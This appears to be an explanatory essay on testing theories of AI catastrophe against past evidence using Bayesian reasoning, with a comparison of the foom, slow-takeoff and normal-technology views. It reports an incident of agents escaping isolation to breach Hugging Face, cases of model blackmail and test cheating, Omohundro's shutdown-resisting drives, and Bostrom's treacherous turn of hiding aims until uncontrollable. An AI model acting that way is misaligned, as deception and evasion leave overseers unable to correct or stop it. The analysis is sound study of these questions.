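# Testing theories of AI risk against the historical record

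## What does it mean to test a theory of AI risk against the record?

Theories of AI risk describe how artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale, including the mechanism, the speed and the warning beforehand. They differ about the warning. Some imply that AI will improve steadily for years, with larger accidents as the systems improve, while others imply that the world will look calm until one system pulls far ahead of everything else. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so nobody can check the theories against one. People can still test them by retrodiction, which means asking how probable each theory made the events that have already happened.

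Forecasters and risk analysts mostly look at three things. The first is the trend in capability: scores on benchmarks, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. The second is the absence, so far, of an intelligence explosion, in which, roughly, AI's own work on AI research drives runaway growth in AI capability. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating that research are not yet large enough to set one off, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. The third is the absence of a very large accident, though there have been smaller ones. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work through cybersecurity tests in isolation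 from one another. Agents from this group coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach was far less severe than the worst outcomes that Chan and colleagues consider, which include human extinction.

### Explosion, foom, takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Arguments about the absence of an intelligence explosion can go wrong before anyone considers the evidence, because the central terms have several meanings. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again.

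Later authors have defined "intelligence explosion" in two different ways. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This stricter definition describes a curve in a mathematical model. Nothing physical reaches infinity, so an explosion in that sense would be absent whichever theory was right. The looser definition describes something that could have happened by now and has not, so its absence can count for or against a theory.

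Cunningham and colleagues also define a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if human labour and computing power stop growing. This acceleration can start and later fade, for instance because data or computing power runs short. They roughly estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to produce it.

"Foom" is narrower than any of these. It means that one AI system becomes far more capable than everything else by improving itself over hours or weeks. The term is central to a long debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. An intelligence explosion in the loose sense need not be a foom, since it could take most of a year and involve several laboratories.

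"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026), a survey of how some thirty publications use these terms, quotes the best-known attempt to make the distinction measurable. Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 that a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas Hanson estimated in 2008 that the economy was doubling around every fifteen years. So even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be an economic upheaval, and a reader who takes "slow" to mean today's pace will test the theory against the wrong observations.

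The most ambiguous term is "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Two economists from the *Economics* paper sorted its uses in a staff note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, use it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it.

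Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on which of these usages is meant. On the broadest usage it began long ago, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that AI has had feedback loops for a long time. Favaro and Clark say that it has not begun in their sense of the term. Two people can therefore agree about everything that has happened in AI laboratories and still disagree about whether a theory that forecast "recursive self-improvement" has come true. It is safer to use the term for AI contributing to the research that makes better AI, and to state separately how strong or autonomous the loop is.

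### Weighing an observation

Once the words are fixed, Bayes' theorem tells how far an observation should move someone between two theories. The handiest version uses odds. In the general form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives, for theories A and B and an observation E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The left side is the odds after the observation. The first bracket is the odds before it, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one theory divided by its probability under the other.

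Suppose theory A gave a probability of 0.9 to another year of smooth progress, theory B gave it 0.6, and the year then passed smoothly. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so a person who started at even odds moves to 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60 percent for A. A person who started at 1 to 4 against A moves to 1.5 to 4, or about 27 percent. The smooth year was consistent with B, which also made it more likely than not, but B still becomes less probable relative to A because A gave the year a higher probability.

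A theory can also remain improbable after strong evidence in its favor. The encyclopedia's running example is a randomly chosen American who was alive at the start of 2000. Learning that the person was 75 or older multiplies the odds that they died that year by about ten, but the probability rises only from just under 1 percent to just over 8 percent. Similarly, someone who starts out thinking a catastrophe theory very unlikely may respond correctly to alarming evidence and still think it unlikely.

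One attraction of this method, according to the encyclopedia, is that people who disagree about a theory's initial plausibility can often agree on how strongly it predicts the data. They can do this if they know an objective probability or a frequency, or know that the theory logically entails the observation. Theories of AI risk rarely supply any of these, because they are mostly verbal arguments and there are no past intelligence explosions from which to calculate a frequency. The 0.9 and the 0.6 are judgements, and much of the disagreement is about them.

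A theory's probabilities for all the possible outcomes must add up to one, so a theory that gives more to one outcome must give less to the others, and no theory can gain support from every outcome. Suppose the next year could bring smooth progress, a sudden jump or stagnation. A theory that permits all three equally gives each a probability of about 0.33. If a rival gave smooth progress 0.8 and smooth progress occurs, the odds shift toward the rival by a factor of 2.4. The permissive theory gains only when the rival gave less than 0.33 to the outcome that occurs. If the rival gave a jump 0.1 and a jump occurs, the odds shift toward the permissive theory by a factor of about 3.3. If the rival also gave each outcome 0.33, no outcome changes the odds.

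Yudkowsky illustrates the temptation to do so in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, with a case from the priest Friedrich Spee, who in 1631 described how courts condemned witches. If the accused had led a wicked life, that proved her guilt, and if she had led a good one, that proved it too, since witches dissemble. Yudkowsky's general principle is that the average of a person's possible later probabilities for a hypothesis, each weighted by the chance of the evidence that would lead to it, must equal the probability the person has now:

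P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The numbers above are consistent with this rule. At even odds between A and B, the chance of a smooth year is 0.75. If the year is smooth, the probability of A rises to 0.6. If it is not, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 and the probability of A falls to 0.2. The expected probability of A after the year is therefore 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as before it.

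Anyone who would treat a very large AI accident as evidence for a theory of danger must treat the absence of one as evidence against it. But the two shifts need not be the same size. If a theory of danger gave such an accident a 5 percent chance by now, and its rival gave 1 percent, an accident would have multiplied the odds in the theory's favor by 5, while the absence of one multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96. Someone who started at even odds would move only to about 49:51. The absence of an accident also shifts the odds only slightly for a threshold theory, which holds that the main danger appears only once AI passes some level of capability. This is reasonable as long as the theory's defenders accept that an early accident would not have been strong evidence for it either.

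### Prediction and retrodiction

A theorist who predicts an outcome commits herself before it is known, while one who retrodicts it already knows what happened. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether this difference affects how strongly the evidence supports a theory, and Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, still found considerable disagreement. Philosophers use the word "accommodation" for building a theory to fit facts that are already known. Predictivism is the view that a fact confirms a theory more strongly if the theorist predicted it than if she accommodated it.

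In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) defends a version of that view and counts Leibniz, Huygens and Peirce among its adherents. In his best-known argument, he imagines two people. One watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. The other writes down all hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory, supported by the same tosses, yet nearly everyone puts more trust in the second person's forecast for the last toss. Maher argues that her success is evidence that her method is reliable. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts, so even a tiny prior chance that she knows something about the coin makes knowledge a more likely explanation than luck. Reciting results after seeing them is not evidence of such knowledge.

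Some philosophers have long denied that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought successful predictions were suited mainly to impressing the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has independent reasons behind it, and that people wrongly credit the timing for the support those reasons provide. In a counterexample from Colin Howson, someone draws many tickets from an urn, with replacement, counts the share of black ones, and proposes that the urn's true share is close to that. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was derived from them.

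John Worrall goes further in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* and argues that it doesn't matter at all whether the theory or the evidence came first. He asks instead whether the theorist needed the evidence to set a free parameter, a value that the core of the theory leaves open. For example, the planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. This follows naturally if the earth is itself a moving planet, as Copernicus held. Ptolemy's followers, who put the earth at the centre, could get the same motion only by adding extra circles and adjusting them to fit. The backward motion therefore favoured Copernicus, even though astronomers had known about it for centuries.

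Whichever side of this dispute is right, the main reason for trusting retrodiction less still holds, because theorists can adjust a theory to fit facts they already know. The phlogiston theory held that burning things give off a substance. When some things turned out to gain weight as they burned, the theory's defenders proposed that the substance had negative weight. Theorists are poor judges of how natural their own adjustments are, so an outsider who learns that a theory came after the facts has some reason to suspect an adjustment. This is a modest form of predictivism, which treats timing as a sign of other things that matter, and Roger White has called it uncontroversial.

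Theories of AI risk are easy to repair in this way. Suppose a theorist expects a sudden jump once AI reaches some level of capability. AI reaches it, no jump comes, and she raises the level. Her revised theory now fits the smooth record. On Worrall's account, the record supports the new level only if there is separate reason to believe in a jump at all, and the record doesn't provide one. Dated forecasts are valuable because they show what the theorist had specified before the event. If she wrote down the level and what should happen there, readers can check which parts of her theory she used the event to set.

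Retrodiction also faces the technical problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates it with Einstein. In 1915 he showed that general relativity accounts for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he rightly became more confident in his theory. But if a person is already certain of the evidence E, then P(E) = 1 and P(H | E) equals P(H) for any hypothesis H, so a strict application of Bayesian updating implies that a known fact cannot confirm anything.

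One reply is that Einstein did learn something new, which was that his theory implied the old fact. This requires him to have been unsure of a logical truth, which the standard axioms of probability do not seem to allow. Howson instead uses the probabilities a person would have had without knowing E. This is the reply that suits the AI record. We set aside our knowledge that the early 2020s passed without an intelligence explosion and ask how likely the theory made that outcome. People who already know how those years went can't fully do this, and the theory's defenders will tend to estimate that likelihood too high.

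The odds between two theories do not show whether either is true. If a person holds two theories at odds of 1 to 2 and then thinks of a third, one proposal that the encyclopedia describes keeps the old ratio and makes the odds 1 : 2 : *x*. The first theory's share falls from 1/3 to 1/(3 + *x*), even though nothing new has happened in the world. In a young field, where people are still inventing theories, a large lead over one rival may therefore be only a weak reason to believe a theory.

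### Few observations, and changing conditions

All of this applies to any theory tested against the past, but the AI record is also short. Likelihood ratios multiply only if the observations are independent once the theory is given. Five independent benchmarks that each favour a theory by 1.5 would together favour it by about 7.6, which would move even odds to 88:12. If all five rose because the same companies bought more of the same chips, they are closer to a single observation, and the odds should be closer to 60:40. The problem is worse for explosions and very large accidents, since there is only one history to look at.

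Few data points also make overfitting easy. A flexible enough curve will pass through every point of a short series but forecast the next one badly. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober use this to explain why prediction can matter. They borrow a correction from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which scores a model by the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting version gives to the data, minus the number of its adjustable parameters. With only a handful of points, an extra parameter seldom improves the fit enough to raise the score, as it can on a long series. This is a reason to be careful with any theory that needs a bend at the end of a trend.

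The early and late parts of the record may not be about the same thing. Draws from Howson's urn support the hypothesis so well because they all come from the same mix of tickets, whereas the way AI research is done has changed. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, on which the share of its approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, and the share of research and development work that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. These are a company's reports about itself, but they describe a large change within the period the record covers. The years when people did nearly all the research are evidence about a laboratory where AI does a quarter of it only to the extent that the theory under test treats the two cases alike.

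## What did the main theories say would be seen before a catastrophe?

Most of the main theories are older than the AI systems that people now test them against. They focus far more on what would happen once AI became very capable than on the years leading up to that point. If a theory implies little about those years, evidence from them can't do much to support or undermine it.

### Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson

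Good's argument for an intelligence explosion implies almost nothing about the period before it. The explosion starts when a machine surpasses people at designing machines, and the argument is the same whether earlier machines improved smoothly or in jumps. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so Good was thinking about a benefit at least as much as a danger. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, according to Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good*, an entry in an online record of AI predictions. He was wrong about the date, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

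Yudkowsky gave a more detailed account in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with Hanson that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He used a bond to explain the central idea. If an investor spends the interest every year, her total return grows linearly, *y* = *mt*, but if she reinvests it, the growth rate is proportional to what she already has, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. Human researchers have improved their tools and knowledge, but their brains have stayed roughly the same. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking algorithms would improve the thing that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky argued that progress was already exponential or faster with constant brains, so there was no reason to expect the same curve once the thinker itself could be improved.

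Yudkowsky thought the feedback could produce either an explosion or almost nothing, and he compared the two cases to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.0006, the reaction grows. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to about a quarter of one percent of its starting size and the second has grown about 400-fold. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify some of its own rules of thumb, made a few improvements and then stalled. Yudkowsky thought a gradual takeoff was unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests the middle ground is somewhat wider, since it identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Such growth might still be quick enough to count as a foom.

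On 3 December 2008 Yudkowsky listed what his analysis allowed and what it ruled out. It allowed programmers to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, as long as the AI couldn't do much to improve itself, though he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. It ruled out a self-modifying AI that improves from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. It also ruled out an AI that keeps improving smoothly, without an intelligence explosion, after its programmers push it past that level. He did not expect a large population of specialised AIs to trade knowledge and skills and speed up together, producing growth like today's but with a shorter doubling time.

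That last scenario was Yudkowsky's guess at what Hanson believed. Hanson mainly objected to the idea that one AI could pull ahead of the world largely by its own efforts. He imagined a company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to improve one another until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew of was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that even excellent tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

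He expected the same of AI. Developers would settle on common standards, copy one another and share content, which would limit any one project's lead. In his preferred scenario, emulations of human brains would come before other human-level AI. He also called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, because he thought a mind also needed a great deal of accumulated content. These claims are about ordinary years of AI development, so people can check them before any takeoff.

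### Basic drives and the treacherous turn

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers take care to prevent it. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win while it is off. Today's AI agents should already show some of these tendencies if they are advanced enough for the argument to apply, but otherwise their behaviour is little evidence for or against it. The paper doesn't specify how advanced a system must be before the drives appear, so a critic and a defender can draw different conclusions from the same docile system.

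Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known reason to discount a calm record. An AI whose aims its makers would reject has a reason to behave well while it is weak enough for them to retrain it or switch it off. Once they can no longer stop it, it can act on its real aims. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. In one of his scenarios, driverless vehicles and military drones cause occasional accidents through poor judgement. The accidents become rarer as the systems get smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, which holds until a system is powerful enough to turn on them.

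Suppose a safe AI has a 99 percent chance of getting through a long period of testing without trouble. An AI with bad aims that it cannot hide might have a 50 percent chance, so a clean result would multiply the odds of safety by about 2. If the AI can hide its aims, its chance might be 98 percent, and a clean result would multiply the odds by only 1.01. Good behaviour by a system that is incapable of such deception is therefore real evidence about that system, but much weaker evidence about a later system that is capable of it.

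Yudkowsky developed a version of this in a written discussion of takeoff speeds (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), arguing that an AI's conduct could change suddenly even if its abilities grew smoothly. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what its actions meant would do nothing hostile, because its operators might catch it, but one that was certain it could hide everything would strike. The gap between the two might be as short as two hours. He accepted that some still weaker AI would partly understand its situation and avoid a few of the things its operators would recognise as bad, but he expected most operators to mistake this warning sign for good behaviour.

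### Slow takeoff and normal technology

Christiano argues for a slow takeoff on the grounds that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse one will change the world almost as much. As a test, he predicts that world output will double over four years before it first doubles over one year. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes a companion prediction that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. In the group's summary of Bostrom's categories, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Much of what Christiano calls slow is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms.

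World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is about 2.8 percent growth a year, roughly a seventh of the rate needed to double in four years.

A comment that appears to be Christiano's, in the discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, uses a simple model to show that the result of the test depends on how fast AI output grows. In the model, world output is human output, set at 1, plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 1, so the total roughly doubled, and a little growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. The takeoff is just slow enough to pass. If AI output grows fivefold every year instead,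 the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.33 to 2.67. AI had added only about a third to world output over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. The commenter originally gave a fast takeoff, by this definition, a 30 percent chance and later raised it to 40–50 percent.

Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that they must have large effects. He points out that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10 percent of our impact on the environment. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be, so they should find useful systems along the way. Yudkowsky replies that the step from chimpanzees to humans still took fairly few genetic changes, which suggests that small changes in design can bring very large gains in generality. He also expects regulation and slow adoption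 to keep early AI from having much effect on economic growth, so in his main scenario the economy grows at about 5 percent a year and then everyone dies within seconds.

Ordinary economic growth in 2026 therefore barely distinguishes the two theories. Both are consistent with it now, but their predictions differ for the last few years before extremely powerful AI, and nobody can identify those years in advance.

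In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any such threshold exists. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to spread through the economy much more slowly than AI methods advance. Factory owners took decades to get large gains from electric power because they had to reorganise their factories around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too. They think people can handle accidents with the kinds of safeguards that work for other technologies. They also made narrower predictions, such as that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

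| Theory | What it expects before the threshold | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion (1965) | Nothing definite about the pace of progress | A machine that surpasses people at designing machines, with no runaway improvement afterwards |
| Yudkowsky's foom (2008) | Progress that depends on human programmers, then a sudden local rise with little warning | AI that reaches the level of a very smart human or higher and keeps improving smoothly, or many specialised AIs that speed up together |
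| Hanson's shared growth (2008) | Many developers who copy and trade with one another, and a broad rise in economic growth | One project that pulls far ahead of everyone else, mostly through its own work |
| Omohundro's basic drives (2008) | Self-protection and resource-seeking in any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system | Advanced goal-seeking systems without these tendencies, although nobody had designed or trained them out |
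| Bostrom's treacherous turn (2014) | Good behaviour, and fewer accidents as systems get smarter | AIs with bad aims that keep revealing them early, even when they are able to hide them |
| Christiano's slow takeoff (2018) | A four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling | A one-year doubling with no complete four-year doubling before it |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology (2025) | Decades of gradual adoption, with accidents that ordinary safeguards can manage | Abrupt change across the economy within a few years, or a loss of control that such safeguards can't prevent |

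### Are theories of doom unfalsifiable?

Hanson raised an early form of this objection in 2008. He wrote that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on nearby matters, where they know a lot, before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky answered that past data often fit several theories equally well. He also asked how anyone could have foreseen the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer at that time might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. This means his rule can fail in the kind of case that worries Yudkowsky.

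Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the objection at greater length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize and say their critics believe its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They criticize the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AIs alien preferences, and that AIs more powerful than people will kill everyone while pursuing those preferences. Because the theory concerns training methods that companies already use, Barnett and colleagues ask for testable predictions about earlier systems, rather than a hostile superintelligence as proof. Without such predictions, they say, the theory is functionally unfalsifiable.

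Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems in their online appendix, including cases in which a model attempted blackmail, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. They say these look just like what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and resembles human misbehaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office.

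The criticism is most convincing when it is about this uneven treatment of good and bad behaviour. Suppose cases like the blackmail had an 80 percent chance of turning up by now under the alien-preferences theory, and a 40 percent chance under its rival. Finding them doubles the odds in favour of the theory, but finding none would have divided the odds by 3, and it is easy to use the treacherous turn as an excuse for ignoring that second change.

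Barnett and colleagues are less fair when they say that the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. Bostrom's version implies that a capable plotter would avoid getting caught, and he published it years before modern chatbots existed, so he didn't devise it to explain why nobody had caught them plotting. The lack of discovered plots therefore doesn't count against his version, but it doesn't support it either.

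Defenders of threshold theories reply that these theories do make sharp claims, but about a later stage. This is true of Yudkowsky's 2008 list. He put the start of that stage roughly at the point where an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook, and he expected the real foom then. If AIs do that and progress stays smooth, he was wrong. But if he was right, people may learn it too late to use the information. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be such a sharp threshold. They expect a long middle range in which AI is hard to control but can't take over the world, much like Microsoft today, and they think developers will be able to find and fix problems during that period. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about this same question of whether the middle range will be long.

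Some defenders add that the smooth progress so far was at most mildly surprising, since they only expected a break once AI could do AI research. But even a mild surprise is evidence against a theory if a rival theory made smooth progress more likely. Someone who was a little surprised but has not lowered their estimate of the theory's probability at all is making a mistake.

Good evidence may also be scarce because the risk is hard to study safely. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out that people shouldn't test by experiment whether AI will cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it won't. Less direct experiments usually require building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if the risk is real. The obvious alternative is a mathematical model, and they ask what one would need to evaluate a common argument for extinction. It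 would need human values that nobody can specify exactly, surroundings that the AI can take apart for resources, an outcome that represents extinction, and some way for the AI to get around restrictions. For example, a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle might persuade a person to act for it, build a helper out of its own parts or rub out the chalk. A model with all these features may be too complex for anyone to solve, so the danger could be what they call "invisible" to current scientific methods.

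Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the danger is real, and their argument doesn't excuse every untested claim. They examine a hypothesis about an AI that pursues its goals to the extreme with unlimited power, and they allow that researchers might break the larger question into parts and study those separately. One such part is whether today's agents resist shutdown or find ways around restrictions, which researchers can test in weak systems. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay complained that critics dismiss demonstrations of such behaviour as artificial. That criticism is sometimes fair, but critics who demand empirical evidence should say beforehand which experiment would be good enough.

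### Which theories can the present record test?

More historical evidence may do less to settle these disputes than people hope. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of pairs. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. In one pairing, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the AI-safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the present state of the technology but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from failures. Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, but the pattern is what we would expect if their theories differ mainly about the future.

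Narayanan and Kapoor's theory and Hanson's can best be tested against the record, because both make claims about what happens in ordinary years. Data on adoption, on the gaps between leading developers and on how fast rivals copy new methods already provide evidence about both. A few years of slow adoption would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view without ruling out a sudden change later, but a sudden transformation of the economy would be very hard for them to explain.

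People can already check whether powerful systems have had slightly weaker precursors that were nearly as useful, as Christiano's theory predicts. His prediction about economic output can't be tested until growth is several times faster than it is today, so the lack of a four-year doubling by 2026 counts very little against him.

The record can already test part of Yudkowsky's foom theory, namely his doubts about specialised AIs and shared improvements. His central prediction concerns AI that can do AI theory, and until recently no system came close to that. Now that AI does a substantial part of the research at some laboratories, smooth progress counts against that prediction more each year. Good's argument also cannot be tested until machines reach a certain ability, in his case being better than people at designing machines.

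The drives that Omohundro described can be tested in today's agents, but only to the extent that those agents pursue their own goals in the way he had in mind. The treacherous turn is the hardest to test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 and were found out. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, an AI that was planning a takeover and understood that its operators might catch it would have waited, so the break-in is poor evidence about how such an AI would behave. If incidents like this became rarer, the reason could be better safety work or better concealment. To tell which, researchers would need evidence about the systems' goals, which a count of incidents can't provide.

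## Has AI progress been smooth, and how well have its trends held?

Whether AI has progressed smoothly depends partly on what counts as a break in the trend. A measure can jump, with one new system landing far above the trend, or its growth rate can increase without any single large step. A change in growth rate can matter more than a jump. For example, if a quantity that doubles every 200 days starts to double every 100 days, it grows about 158-fold over the next two years instead of about 13-fold.

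Smooth progress can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it but the slope is very steep. The comparison describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Within another year, some AIs are far above human level. The model has no sudden jumps, so a smooth record is only weak evidence that takeoff will be slow.

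### Jumps in older technologies

If jumps are rare in the history of technology, a theory that expects one from AI needs a special reason for it. The best-known attempt to count them is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. The group measured a jump by how many years earlier a new record came than it would have on the earlier trend. Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. At that rate, going from 600 to 800 would take 100 years, so a new record of 800 today is a jump of 95 years. The group recorded every jump of more than ten years and classed those of more than a hundred as large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for a departure from it to mean much.

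The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of ten or more years of progress, spread over 20 of the trends. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, including the first nuclear weapon. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT, by weight, to twice its strength, and in 1945 they reached about 4,500 times its strength. About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump. Because the group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, it treats that share as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

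A given trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump each year. At that rate, an ordinary trend has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without one. If AI were ten times as prone to jumps, it would still have about a 90 percent chance of a smooth decade. A smooth decade would therefore favour the view that AI is no more prone to jumps than other trends by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

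The study's two AI trends were both smooth. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no ten-year jump, and Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out because the series is so even. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But the study measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, so the faster a quantity has been growing, the more it must increase to register a large jump. A quantity that doubles every 200 days would have to increase about 300,000-fold at once to register a ten-year jump. A tenfold increase overnight would alarm many people but count as less than two years of progress.

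The size of a jump also depends on the curve that the researcher extends. The SS *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But naval ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date, here the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. The data stop around the late 1860s, but Grace's impression is that not much happened for a while, and it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. This example is a reason for caution about similar curves fitted to AI progress.

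Some of the jumps came from smooth progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually in speed and range after 1903, but could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly some 1,600 miles nonstop. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they were about four times faster than the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent. Grace points out that someone who followed the separate trend for rockets could have predicted the jump. Someone who holds a threshold theory of AI can therefore accept every smooth capability curve and still expect a sudden change in what AI can do to the world. The theory would be more convincing if its defenders could name the threshold and show which curve is approaching it.

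Sharp changes in the rate of progress were also common. From a quick look, Grace counted them in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. In the land speed record, the change in rate mattered much more than any jump. Progress went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour each year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, yet no record was even ten years ahead of the long-run trend. Grace calls the link between jumps and faster growth a quick observation that needs checking. If it is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

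### Emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about jumps in what language models can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described dozens of "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, models of many sizes scored close to zero, while the largest ones did much better. If nobody could foresee such jumps, a dangerous ability might also appear unexpectedly.

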